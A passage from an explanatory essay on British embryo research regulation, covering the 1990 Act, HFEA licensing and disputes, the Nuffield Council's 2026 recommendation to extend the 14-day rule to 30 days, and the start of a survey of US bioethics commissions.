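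The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* called this a "neat sidestep", and it spared a divided government from taking a position. It also separated embryo research, which divided Parliament, from questions on which agreement was more likely. Whichever clause won, a statutory authority would license fertility treatment and the storage of embryos, and cloning and human–animal hybrids would become crimes. Members who wanted regulation did not have to worry that losing the vote on research would defeat the whole bill. And since this was a government bill, opponents could not easily use up its debating time, as Skinner had done with Powell's bill.

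The bill went first to the Lords, which chose to permit research for up to 14 days. To give MPs the same choice, Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the House, tabled amendments that would restore the ban on research. The Commons debated them on 23 April 1990. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1990), there was a plastic model of a foetus in every MP's post that morning. Clarke set out both sides of the argument, then gave his own view, which drew on the same facts as the Warnock committee's. He could not regard the early embryo as a person whom the criminal law must protect, partly because it might still develop into more than one.

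MPs rejected the ban on embryo research by 366 votes to 195, according to the Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, though its totals may include the MPs who counted the votes. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990.

### What carried the Act

In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics attributes the Act's success and longevity to the ethical foundations laid by the Warnock report. The content of the law supports this view, since the 14-day limit, the licensing authority and the criminal penalties all came from the report. Newton told MPs in 1988 that the report "remains the foundation" of the discussion.

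The report's moral authority explains less about the votes. It had been out for seven months when MPs backed Powell by more than three to one, and its arguments were the same in 1990. By then, however, scientists had campaigned for five years and could show a medical result. Winston believed that the Hammersmith pregnancy had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament, though he was hardly a neutral judge. Organisation alone can't explain the change, because the other side was well organised too. On the day of Skinner's filibuster, MPs presented petitions against Powell's bill with 4,065 signatures, compared with the 2 million in favour of protecting embryos. The prospect of preventing disease probably influenced MPs more than the lobbying did. The government's delay also helped, because it gave scientists time to turn that prospect into a result. The review of Mulkay's book treats the delay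 as tacit support for the scientists, but a split Cabinet would also have had reason to put the matter off.

It is also unclear how many MPs changed their minds. Only 304 voted in 1985, compared with 561 in 1990. Votes for a ban fell by 43, while votes against one rose by 300. A general election took place between the two votes, and the totals could hide MPs switching in both directions, but the simplest explanation is that supporters of research won mainly because of MPs who had not voted in 1985. The Scientist's estimate in the late 1980s that four in five MPs opposed research had left out everyone who abstained or stayed away.

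Warnock's scheme gave MPs who were uneasy about research but reluctant to ban it something to vote for. *The embryo as moral work object* treats the promise of a public licensing authority as crucial to the Act's passage, because the authority would make scientists accountable to people outside their profession. The scheme also partly met Powell's objection to handing over Parliament's judgment, since the statute set the time limit and the permitted purposes. The scientists had to accept those restrictions to win, because after the 1985 vote Parliament was unlikely to permit research without a legal limit.

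## The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

The HFEA took over licensing from the medical profession's voluntary body in August 1991. That year Montgomery, in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, called the 1990 Act the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable. He expected governments to copy the licensing authority in other fields if it succeeded.

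### What the law forbids and what it licenses

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans some activities outright and others without a licence. No licence can allow anyone to place a human embryo in an animal or to break the 14-day rule, which does not count time the embryo spends frozen. It is also a crime to place a non-human embryo in a woman. The same applies to an embryo with altered DNA, with one exception for mitochondrial disease.

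Creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body requires a licence. Clinics also need a licence to store eggs or sperm and to treat patients with donated ones.

Breaking an outright ban is punishable by up to ten years in prison, and creating or using embryos without a licence by up to two years. Prosecutions in England and Wales need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which largely protects scientists from the private prosecutions that Warnock said they feared.

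A research licence covers a specific project that must need human embryos, so the HFEA should refuse work that could be done just as well with animal embryos. Each activity must also be "necessary or desirable" for a purpose on a statutory list. The original list concentrated on reproduction, including infertility and miscarriage. Ministers extended it in 2001 to stem cell therapies and serious disease, according to the explanatory notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. "Desirable" is a loose word and the list is now long, so the outright bans and the need for human embryos probably restrict researchers more than the list does.

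### Members, inspectors and fees

The health secretary appoints every member of the Authority, for up to three years at a time. *Schedule 1* of the Act bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair: anyone who is or has been a doctor, in any specialty; anyone who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body; and anyone who has helped decide to fund research on them. People from these groups must make up at least a third, but fewer than half, of the other members. The Authority had 14 members when Roland Green led the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2023), so the law required four or five members from these groups and at least nine lay members.

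Members rely on about 76 staff, including inspectors who must visit every licensed site at least once every two years. The inspectors examine performance data and written procedures, watch the work, and talk to the site's staff and patients.

Licence fees supplied about 80% of the Authority's income in 2023. Clinics paid £85 for each IVF cycle, and charges per treatment brought in almost all of the £5.8 million in fees. Research centres paid £500 or £750 per application, which almost certainly did not cover the cost of inspecting them. Relying on fees makes the Authority less dependent on ministers' budgets but exposes it to changes in demand for treatment. Its income from clinics fell by 18% in the first year of the pandemic.

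### One application: genome editing, 2015–2016

In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to renew her laboratory's research licence and add genome editing to it. She wanted to use CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable particular genes in donated embryos and find out which ones an embryo needs in its first week.

A project like this also needs approval from a health service research ethics committee. Imperial College London's *HFEA License Applications* (2024) tells researchers to get this approval before they apply for a licence. But Niakan's ethics committee had first advised the laboratory to wait for the HFEA, according to the HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016). An outside scientist reviewed the application and supported the idea of using such techniques to study gene function. Inspectors visited on 20 October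 2015 and found one shortcoming, the missing ethics approval.

The Licence Committee considered the application on 14 January 2016 and approved it on condition that no editing took place until the ethics committee had agreed. The HFEA pointed out in its announcement that transferring the embryos to a woman would be illegal. In 2017 Niakan's team reported that embryos without a working copy of the gene OCT4 usually failed to develop properly.

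The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) set out how the committee now works. It has at most seven members and needs three for a meeting. Applicants normally see the inspector's recommendation before the meeting and can comment on it. A legal adviser attends every meeting, and scientific advisers may attend too. Advisers can step in if they think the committee is about to make a mistake, but they have no vote. If the committee rejects their advice, it must record why. Members may not abstain, and if the vote is tied, the applicant gets no licence.

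Experts assess whether the science is sound and the laboratory competent, while a committee with a lay majority decides whether the project meets the legal test. These roles overlap because whether a project needs human embryos is partly a technical question. Lay members who hear from only one reviewer, who supports the project, have little basis for challenging that opinion.

Many decisions never reach lay members. A panel of three employees grants most clinic licences and renews research licences that raise nothing complex or controversial. Officials who are unsure where to send a case are supposed to send it to this panel. New research projects still go to the committee.

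If the committee intends to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant, who has 28 days to respond. A committee with different members, normally from outside the Authority, hears any objections. The applicant can then appeal to an independent appeals committee and, on a point of law, to the High Court. The 2023 review found that the appeals committee had rarely met.

Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, called the 2016 decision "a victory for level-headed regulation over moral panic" in comments collected by the Science Media Centre. But Parliament had made the committee's task easier. Most public anxiety about genome editing concerned the birth of genetically altered children, which the Act already prohibited, so the committee only had to judge a laboratory experiment.

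### Human–animal embryos, 2007–2008

In November 2006, teams at Newcastle University and King's College London applied to put the nucleus of a human cell into a cow's egg after removing the egg's own nucleus. They hoped to obtain stem cells for studying disease without using human eggs, which are scarce. Almost all the DNA in the resulting embryo would be human.

The 1990 Act did not clearly cover such embryos, and in December 2006 the government proposed to ban them. The HFEA concluded that they probably fell within its powers but postponed its decision to consult the public. Many participants were uneasy at first but became more favourable when they heard what the research was for. Scientists lobbied against the ban, and the government had abandoned it by May 2007. In September the Authority decided it could license such research in principle, and its committee approved both projects in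 January 2008.

Parliament was debating a new bill at the time, and opponents objected that an appointed body had decided the matter before Parliament could. But researchers were entitled to a decision under the existing law, and Parliament remained free to overrule it. In May 2008, MPs rejected a ban by 336 votes to 176. The amended Act calls these embryos "human admixed embryos". It requires a licence to create them, applies the 14-day limit to them, and forbids placing them in a woman or an animal.

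The HFEA spent more than a year deciding whether to permit the technique, but very little research followed. Researchers soon gave it up because funding bodies turned the teams down and scientists had meanwhile learned to make similar stem cells by reprogramming ordinary adult cells.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. In pronuclear transfer, an embryologist fertilises an egg from the mother and another from a donor, then removes the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replaces it with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child inherits nuclear DNA from its parents and nearly all its mitochondrial DNA from the donor.

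This was a bigger step than editing embryos that would never leave the laboratory, because the child can pass on the change. The 2008 reform had already allowed ministers to make an exception to the ban on altered embryos, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease and only if both Houses of Parliament approved.

The government asked the HFEA for a scientific assessment, and the Authority convened a panel of experts that reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but asked for further experiments. The HFEA also consulted the public in 2012 through workshops, a survey, open meetings and written responses, and reported general support for the treatment, provided it was safe enough. In February 2015 MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and peers by 280 to 48.

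Opponents argued that no amount of laboratory work could show that the children would be healthy, and that Parliament was breaching a limit on inheritable genetic changes that many other countries observed. Supporters replied that affected families already faced a known and terrible risk. The regulations did not allow changes to nuclear DNA, so Parliament kept most of that limit in place.

Clinics could not offer the treatment immediately after the votes. The expert panel reported a fourth time in 2016 and recommended cautious use for patients who had no good alternative. The HFEA accepted this recommendation in December and licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017. A separate HFEA committee must also approve the treatment for each named patient.

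The Newcastle team published its results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2025. Of 22 women who had begun treatment with pronuclear transfer, seven had given birth to eight babies and another was pregnant. Faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the levels that usually cause disease. The results are encouraging, but the children were very young and some had inherited a little of the faulty DNA, so doctors will have to follow them for years. By then, ten years after Parliament voted for it, the system had allowed the contested treatment on a small scale.

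### Disputes over the Authority's reach

Opponents of embryo research have argued in court that the HFEA was acting outside the Act. In 2001 Bruno Quintavalle, for the ProLife Alliance, argued that the Act did not cover cloned embryos because it defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. A win would have left cloning unregulated and put pressure on Parliament to legislate. The High Court agreed that November, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law against placing a cloned embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that the Act covered cloned embryos, because Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body, however scientists made them.

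Josephine Quintavalle, of the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, challenged the HFEA's decision to allow tissue typing. Doctors wanted to choose an embryo whose tissue would match that of a sick sibling, so that the baby could be a donor. One question was whether such a test was "necessary or desirable for the purpose of assisting women to carry children". The High Court ruled that it was not, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Quintavalle) v HFEA* (2003), and the House of Lords upheld the Authority's decision in 2005. The judges accepted that an embryo's suitability could depend on what the mother wanted, which gave the HFEA very wide discretion over which traits parents might select. Parliament narrowed that discretion in 2008 by listing the permitted reasons for testing embryos, including tissue matching for a seriously ill sibling.

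Patients have sued for the opposite reason, because the HFEA refused them permission. Diane Blood wanted to conceive with sperm that doctors had taken from her husband while he was in a coma, but he had not consented in writing. In *R v. Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority ex parte Blood* (1997), the Court of Appeal agreed that treatment in Britain would be unlawful. It told the HFEA to reconsider whether she could take the sperm abroad, and the HFEA then let her do so. *M, R v HFEA* (2016) concerned a couple who wanted to use their dead daughter's eggs to have a grandchild, and the Court of Appeal again told the HFEA to reconsider its refusal.

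A statute written in 1990 could not name every later technique, so judges ended up deciding how far the Act extended. Critics can fairly object to this, but the broad reading in the cloning case meant that nobody could clone embryos without a licence.

### Is the Authority too close to researchers?

Scientists obtained the permission they sought in all three decisions described above, which critics of embryo research see as a sign of deference. The approval rate alone proves little, because researchers have no reason to submit projects that the Act rules out and can correct other faults during review and inspection. According to the 2023 review, the HFEA had sometimes found that new procedures failed the "necessary or desirable" test even though it thought they could benefit patients, whereas a regulator that simply deferred to its field would have approved them.

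Supporters of research also complain about the Authority. As MPs prepared for their last debate on the 2008 reform, the Progress Educational Trust's *Strict research licence requirements are too prohibitive* argued that the rules were too tight. In 2023 the Trust wrote that research seemed to be "an afterthought for the HFEA". Complaints from both sides make it hard to argue that researchers control the HFEA, though they do not show that it has struck the right balance.

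### Attempts to abolish it

Governments have twice tried to abolish the HFEA. The UK Government's *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007) would have merged it with the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of organs and tissue. But the government acknowledged in the same document that the 1990 Act had worked well. Ministers dropped the merger later that year after a parliamentary committee opposed it.

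In 2010 a new government proposed to divide the HFEA's work between the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, and a new research regulator. The idea had some merit, since IVF had become a common treatment and the commission was much larger than the HFEA and could fine the providers it inspected. But the government left the plan out of its 2012 health legislation because the legal framework was too complex. When ministers consulted the public that year, 75% of respondents opposed the transfer, and an independent review in 2013 recommended keeping the HFEA.

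The Department of Health and Social Care's 2023 review also concluded that a merger would save little and might lose specialist knowledge and public confidence. None of its interviewees wanted a transfer, though many came from the fertility sector and were used to the existing arrangement. The review conceded that a larger regulator could leave the most sensitive decisions to an independent specialist committee. Britain could therefore have kept lay judgment on embryos without a separate agency. The HFEA survived partly because people trusted it and partly because abolishing it would have meant rewriting a complicated law.

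### Weak sanctions

The Act sets severe penalties for researchers who keep an embryo too long, but gives the HFEA few ways to discipline a clinic that treats its patients badly. The HFEA explained in *Modernising fertility law* (2023) that it could revoke a clinic's licence, suspend it or add conditions, but only if it had grounds for revocation or at least suspected them. It could not impose fines. Closing a clinic also harms patients in the middle of treatment, so a poor clinic may stay open longer than it should. If a clinic challenges a decision other than a suspension, the decision does not take effect until the challenge is over, which can take many months.

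These gaps matter more now than in 1990. Private patients paid for about 65% of treatment in 2023, and investors owned many clinics. Some clinics sell "add-ons", extra treatments that often have little evidence behind them. The HFEA rates the evidence for each add-on, but it cannot stop clinics from offering those with the worst rating.

Persuasion has sometimes worked. Twins and triplets are the biggest health risk of IVF, and the HFEA worked with professional bodies to discourage doctors from transferring several embryos at once. The multiple birth rate fell from 23% in 2007 to 5% in 2021. But doctors had good medical reasons to cooperate, whereas a clinic loses income when it stops selling an add-on.

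The HFEA asked for the power to fine clinics and to act earlier, and the 2023 review supported both requests. Some respondents to the HFEA's consultation feared that rich clinics would treat fines as a business cost or pass them on to patients. The HFEA answered that fines had improved compliance in other sectors and would add to its existing powers.

### A law that ages

Parliament has substantially updated the Act only once, in 2008. The HFEA argued in 2023 that some scientific developments could not go ahead until Parliament reopened the whole statute, which it rarely has time to do. The HFEA proposed letting selected clinics try unproven techniques under close supervision. It also wanted Parliament to be able to change some limits, including the 14-day rule, by approving regulations, as Parliament had done for mitochondrial donation.

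The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A Briefing on the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority (HFEA) Consultation* called the Authority's plans "extreme" and objected to giving it more discretion. The 2023 review was more favourable to the HFEA but found the proposals for future science vague. It warned that people might worry about how a government would use powers to change the rules without a full parliamentary debate. The HFEA had tried to address this concern by proposing public discussion before any major change and regular reports to a parliamentary committee, so that nobody could accuse it of "writing its own rules".

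Mitochondrial donation is a weaker precedent than the HFEA suggested. In 2008 MPs knew which kind of disease the future regulations would address, and they could judge whether preventing it justified an exception. If MPs passed a general power to accommodate new science, they would be agreeing to changes nobody could yet describe. A narrow power for each foreseeable technique would avoid that problem but would not cover unforeseen discoveries.

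The government asked for these recommendations but has not introduced a bill to implement them. The HFEA was still calling for modern legislation in its 2025–26 annual report.

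## The Nuffield Council and the revision of the 14-day rule

The 1990 Act set no date for reviewing the 14-day rule, whereas France revises its bioethics law on a schedule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a private body with no legal powers, has since carried out the most extensive British review of the rule. In December 2026 it recommended that Parliament raise the limit to 30 days.

### A private council doing public work

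In the late 1980s Warnock and the lawyer Ian Kennedy were among those calling for a national ethics committee. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recalls, in an account of its origins, that the government saw no need for one. A paper given at iCHSTM (2013), a congress on the history of science, reports that politicians expected such a committee to obstruct research and politicise ethics. Yet governments were willing to create a licensing authority with the power to stop research altogether, so perhaps they objected more to a committee that could choose its own subjects.

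The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that mainly funds research on education, welfare and justice, held a conference on the idea, and its trustees set up the council in 1991. Since 1994 the foundation has shared the cost with the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, a charity that funds biomedical research. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Funding*, the three fund the council in five-year cycles and have committed money until the end of 2028. The council is legally part of the foundation but operates independently.

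The MRC's *The Nuffield Council on Bioethics* lists clinicians, lawyers, nurses, philosophers, scientists and theologians among the council's members. The council chooses them for their expertise, not as representatives of any group. Its terms of reference, set out in the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics*, are to identify ethical questions, arrange for people to examine them independently, take part in public debate and make recommendations. The government has no duty to respond. According to the 2013 congress paper, council members celebrated their independence from government, but it also weakened their influence on policy.

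*Should the UK have a national ethics committee*, an older comment article from PET, described Britain as virtually alone in western Europe in having no government-appointed national ethics committee, and the Nuffield Council as the nearest equivalent. The council does similar work mainly because no state body took it on. In October 2026, for example, it announced that it would lead a group writing British guidance on neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

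Ministers can't abolish the council, but its funders could stop paying for it, and two of the three also fund the kind of research it judges. Wellcome paid for the review of the 14-day rule. It had also funded the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme whose scientists hoped their own public consultation would lead to such a review, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*. Nothing shows that Wellcome influenced the findings. A state council would instead have faced the suspicion that ministers had steered it.

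### Thirteen days in a dish

In 2016, teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days, nearly twice as long as anyone had before. They used no tissue from a womb, and destroyed the embryos afterwards. For the first time, the 14-day limit was about to stop an experiment that scientists might otherwise have continued.

Scientists disagreed about what to do next. BioEdge reported that Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who had grown the Cambridge embryos, saw benefits in a longer limit but wanted the public, ethicists and scientists to agree before any change. The IVF specialist Simon Fishel was already calling for a limit of about 28 days.

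Researchers often call the third and fourth weeks of development a "black box". Few can study embryos of that age directly, because tissue donated after miscarriages and terminations becomes available only from about day 28. During gastrulation, which starts at around day 14, a single layer of cells becomes three, each of which forms different organs. Scientists think errors at this stage cause some congenital defects.

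It is still uncertain whether anyone could keep a human embryo alive through this period. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics searched the literature in 2025 and found no published study that had cultured one past 14 days, even from countries where the law might allow it, although an article in PoliticsHome stated that this was already possible. The embryos grown for 12 or 13 days had not developed entirely normally. The best evidence comes from monkey embryos, which researchers have cultured to about 27 days, but the same methods may not work for human embryos.

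The council first considered the question soon after the 2016 experiments, at a workshop it held for experts from several fields. The experts thought that longer culture might eventually bring large benefits but saw no particular reason to expect rapid progress. Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the council, concluded that Parliament was unlikely to change the law without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case" (quoted in the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*).

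In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, removed culturing human embryos beyond 14 days from its guidelines' list of prohibited experiments. The revised guidelines allowed case-by-case review in countries where the law and public opinion supported it. British law stayed the same, but defenders of the 14-day rule could no longer say that scientists' own international guidelines required it.

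### Embryos that nobody fertilised

Embryo models put a different kind of pressure on the Act. Scientists grow these structures from stem cells to resemble an embryo or part of one. Some models resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, but they generally lack the region where the brain develops and the tissues needed for implantation. Other models are more complete, and researchers have reported ways to add a brain-like region.

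Britain has no specific law on these models. The Act counts days from the start of the process that creates an embryo, but a model made from stem cells involves no fertilisation and may resemble a much older embryo from the start, so it is unclear when an inspector should start counting. A court might apply the broad reading of the Act from the 2003 cloning case to a sufficiently complete model, but nobody can say how complete it would have to be.

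In 2024 the research network Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust proposed a code of practice, much as doctors had set up voluntary licensing in 1985 while Parliament delayed. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Moris et al., 2026) proposed an ethical framework.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks good embryo models are unlikely to remove the need to keep real embryos for longer, because scientists can only find out whether a model is accurate by comparing it with an embryo. The council also asks whether it would be consistent to forbid an experiment on an embryo while allowing it on a model that closely resembles one. Someone who values embryos for their potential to become a person could answer yes, provided that the model has no such potential, but the difference would be harder to justify for someone who cares about features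 such as a developing nervous system.

### The regulator proposes 28 days

In late 2024 the HFEA recommended a new maximum of 28 days. Researchers would apply case by case to go beyond 14 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024). Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, confirmed that Parliament would also have to remove or change the law's reference to the primitive streak. Otherwise, experiments would still have to end at about two weeks. The Health Council of the Netherlands had already proposed a 28-day limit for Dutch law.

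A 28-day limit would cover the black box and end at about the time donated tissue becomes available. This is a reason to choose 28 days, but it is based on what scientists need rather than on a change in the embryo on that day.

According to the HFEA, Thompson also argued that the proposal would help Britain remain a country where science and clinical innovation "can flourish". Whether a regulator should promote the field it licenses is a fair question, though the HFEA had no power to make the change and acknowledged that the decision belonged to Parliament.

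### The review of 2025–2026

The Nuffield Council began its own review in early 2025. The plan, set out in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule*, had four overlapping phases:

1. From March to July 2025 the council would study the science and what it might achieve in the short, medium and long term.
2. From May to October 2025 it would review the ethical arguments.
3. From July 2025 to May 2026 it would hold a public dialogue.
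4. From January to mid-2026 a working group would weigh all the evidence and compare possible policies.

Sarah Devaney, a professor of healthcare law at Manchester, chaired the group. Fifteen people served on it, two of them sharing a place. Three were developmental or stem cell biologists, and two were doctors, a clinical geneticist and the head of a fertility service. The other ten worked mainly in law, philosophy, bioethics, social science or health equity, so lay members outnumbered specialists by two to one. However, all fifteen had held academic posts. Unlike Warnock's committee, which had included social workers and a theologian, the group had no members from either profession.

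Frances Flinter, the geneticist, was also a member of the HFEA, which had already called for an extension. The council published a register of members' interests, which lets outsiders see such connections but does not remove them.

In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics told parliamentarians that it did not aim to advocate a particular outcome, but six months later it recommended one. These positions don't really conflict, because the original plan included a consensus report on the most appropriate options, and a review can start without a conclusion and still reach one. Still, the council would have done better to say from the start that it might make a recommendation.

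### What the public heard and said

In the first of the dialogue's two parts, called Community Conversations, the council wanted to hear from people whom medical research tends to overlook and people with relevant personal experience. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) reports that 135 people had taken part by February 2026. Some attended workshops or drop-in sessions, and others gave long interviews, for which they received up to £70.

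The second part was a Citizens' Summit of about 110 people. The polling company Ipsos chose them to roughly reflect the country's population. It drew them from a panel of 25,000, which was itself a random sample of the population. They met for 25 hours over two months, in four online sessions and two in person. Each received £540 and help with travel and childcare.

This method avoided the bias in the letters that Warnock's committee had received. People at the summit had not volunteered because they felt strongly about embryos, and they had time to learn about the subject before giving an opinion. The drawback is that organisers decided what they learned. The council appointed a separate Oversight Group, chaired by the historian of science Nick Hopwood, to check the materials for balance. Its members included ethicists, embryologists, a consultant on faith and Marta Shahbazi, first author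 of the 2016 Cambridge paper. *A tribute to Dr Marta Shahbazi (1985-2026)* (Norcross and Starr, 2026) praises her contribution to the field.

Participants also listened to nine short fictional conversations set in three possible futures for the rule. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith. In another, a woman and her aunt, a doctor, talk about new research into repeated miscarriage. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* pairs the miscarriage story with a question about how hope and uncertainty should affect decisions today. Such stories make an abstract question easier to discuss, but they may bias the answer, because a listener can sympathise far more easily with a woman who has lost several pregnancies than with an embryo.

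The organisers decided against a vote, so the share of participants who would have chosen 30 days is unknown. They wanted to find out which values people applied and how they reached their views. By April 2026 Ipsos had found that the values people expressed in the Community Conversations closely matched those at the summit, according to minutes in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026). The council later reported that participants cared about a clear limit in law, an expectation that the research would benefit the public, and strong oversight. On this reasoning, the benefits can justify longer research only if someone outside the laboratory controls it.

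Some people did not want a modest extension, and the Oversight Group advised Ipsos to include the views of those who favoured a lower limit or none. It also asked whether participants had changed their minds during the process and, if so, why. The answers would help to show whether the sessions had informed people or steered them.

Earlier evidence pointed in the same direction. When YouGov asked 1,740 people in 2017 about extending the limit to 28 days, 48% were in favour, 19% wanted to keep the 14-day limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research and 23% did not know. In a smaller public dialogue in 2023, participants were generally open to a modest extension but worried that it might lead to further extensions or to the genetic engineering of people.

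### Why thirty days, and on what conditions

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its findings on 8 December 2026. It found a strong case for extending the limit to a maximum of 30 days, under strict conditions. Parliament would write the new maximum into law. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce as a condition of the licence. A team approved for 19 days, for example, would breach its licence if it continued to day 20.

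The council chose 30 days so that researchers could study the early formation of organs and the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Spina bifida can result when the tube fails to close properly. Closure normally finishes at about four weeks, which is probably why the council went two days beyond the HFEA's figure. It hoped that the research would also lead to more successful IVF and fewer miscarriages.

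The Warnock committee's argument from twinning can't support the new limit, because the primitive streak appears long before day 30. The committee's point about pain still applies, since the brain has barely begun to form at 30 days. The new limit also falls before day 40, which is important in Jewish thought and is the earliest date that many Islamic commentators give for the arrival of the soul. But none of this explains why the limit should be day 30 in particular. The number comes from what scientists want to observe, and in 1983 Warnock's secretariat had warned against the similar approach of basing the limit on what laboratories could do.

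The project-specific limits are a better idea than the number itself. If an embryo's moral value grows as it develops, then research on day 25 needs a stronger justification than research on day 15. The council's scheme accounts for this difference, which a single limit ignores, and keeps a maximum that an inspector can check by counting days. It also gives the HFEA more discretion, and lay members would depend heavily on scientists when judging whether a project needed its last few days.

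### Reactions

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* collected comments on the day of publication. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, called the 14-day rule "an ethical question for society, not a scientific one". She praised the council for seeking out marginalised groups and argued that the public wanted research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, which requires studying the stages at which they arise. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute also welcomed the proposal, provided that review and oversight were robust. Both had reviewed a draft of the council's 2025 briefing on the science, which was a sensible way to check facts but meant that they were not complete outsiders to the review.

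Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, was much more critical. She pointed out that the public knew about the expected benefits only because scientists had described them, and that scientists stood to gain most directly from the change. Researchers had once promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, and Smajdor thought those claims now looked exaggerated. The council itself had called the benefits hypothetical in its briefing and asked how likely they were. If scientists overestimate the benefits, public dialogue alone can't correct the error, because even a representative group that reasons carefully will be relying on their estimate.

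### A stable limit or a movable one

The case for keeping the 14-day limit rests partly on its record. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, calls the rule a notable success and credits its clarity, its stability and the trust it has built. A 30-day limit would be just as clear but less stable, at least at first. It might also reduce trust somewhat, because people who accepted embryo research on the understanding that it would stop at 14 days could feel deceived. Many other countries copied the British limit, so changing it in Britain could also weaken it elsewhere.

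Opponents also fear a slippery slope, in which each extension makes the next one harder to refuse until researchers are working on fetuses. Supporters reply that responsible legislators review limits, and that the rule marks a point where society stops and decides whether to go further. This is reasonable, but supporters also need to explain what would lead society to keep the limit. In 1984 the limit rested on a fact about the embryo. If it now depends on the value of the next experiment, there will nearly always be a case for extending it.

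Another argument for waiting is that scientists have hardly used the time they have. Research on the second week only became practical in 2016, and embryos may not develop in a dish as they would in a womb. PET answers that the limit discourages this work, because researchers find it harder to get approval and funding for a project that runs close to 14 days. It also argues that longer culture would make better use of scarce donated embryos. Neither argument shows that experiments on embryos in their third and fourth weeks would succeed, but opponents can't treat the small amount of second-week research as proof that scientists don't need more time.

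Smajdor's most serious charge was that the 14-day rule may never have been a moral constraint. She argued that it forbade something scientists could not yet do, and that they began asking for an extension once they could. On this view, the rule was a symbol that reassured the public but did not restrict researchers.

The years since 2016 count against part of Smajdor's argument. The law did not change when scientists reached the limit, and a decade later British researchers still had to destroy their embryos by day 14. The council had also declined to call for an extension after its first workshop. The rule therefore did constrain research, although only from 26 years after the Act. But the reason for the council's earlier refusal supports Smajdor, because the workshop found that scientific promise was lacking. Reopening the question required only better prospects for the research, and no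 new moral argument about the embryo.

The rule also leaves any extension to Parliament. A laboratory that wants a fifteenth day can't get it from its funders, its ethics committee or the HFEA. Devaney (2026), in *Regulate to Innovate*, a blog post published five months before the findings, credited the Act's long life partly to amendments Parliament had made in response to scientific pressure. On that account, a limit can be changed and still be binding, as long as the people it binds can't change it themselves.

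## United States bioethics commissions since 1974

The United States has had a succession of national bioethics bodies that mostly gave advice, but never a licensing authority like the HFEA. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) counts nine of these bodies between 1974 and 2016. All nine worked within the same political system, but their mandates and powers differed, and their effects ranged from changes in the law to almost nothing.

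| Body | Active | Created by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects | 1974–1978 | Congress | Federal rules for research on people |
| Ethics Advisory Board | 1978–1980 | Health department | Closed before approving any IVF project |
| President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine | 1980–1983 | Congress | State laws defining death; guidance that courts used on ending treatment |
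| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1988–1989 | Congress | No reports |
| Human Embryo Research Panel | 1994 | National Institutes of Health | President and Congress overrode its main advice |
| Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments | 1994–1995 | President Clinton | Public account of Cold War experiments; presidential apology |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | 1996–2001 | President Clinton | Proposed laws that Congress did not pass |
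| President's Council on Bioethics | 2001–2009 | President George W. Bush | Reports setting out rival arguments; no law on cloning |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 2010–2016 | President Obama | Ten reports; no successor |

### The National Commission

In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a commission to study the social and moral effects of new medical science. The heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg warned Congress that a commission would obstruct research. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought many decisions about the new biology were not purely technical and needed public deliberation, a view close to the one Warnock later held. The House of Representatives did not take up the proposed commission.

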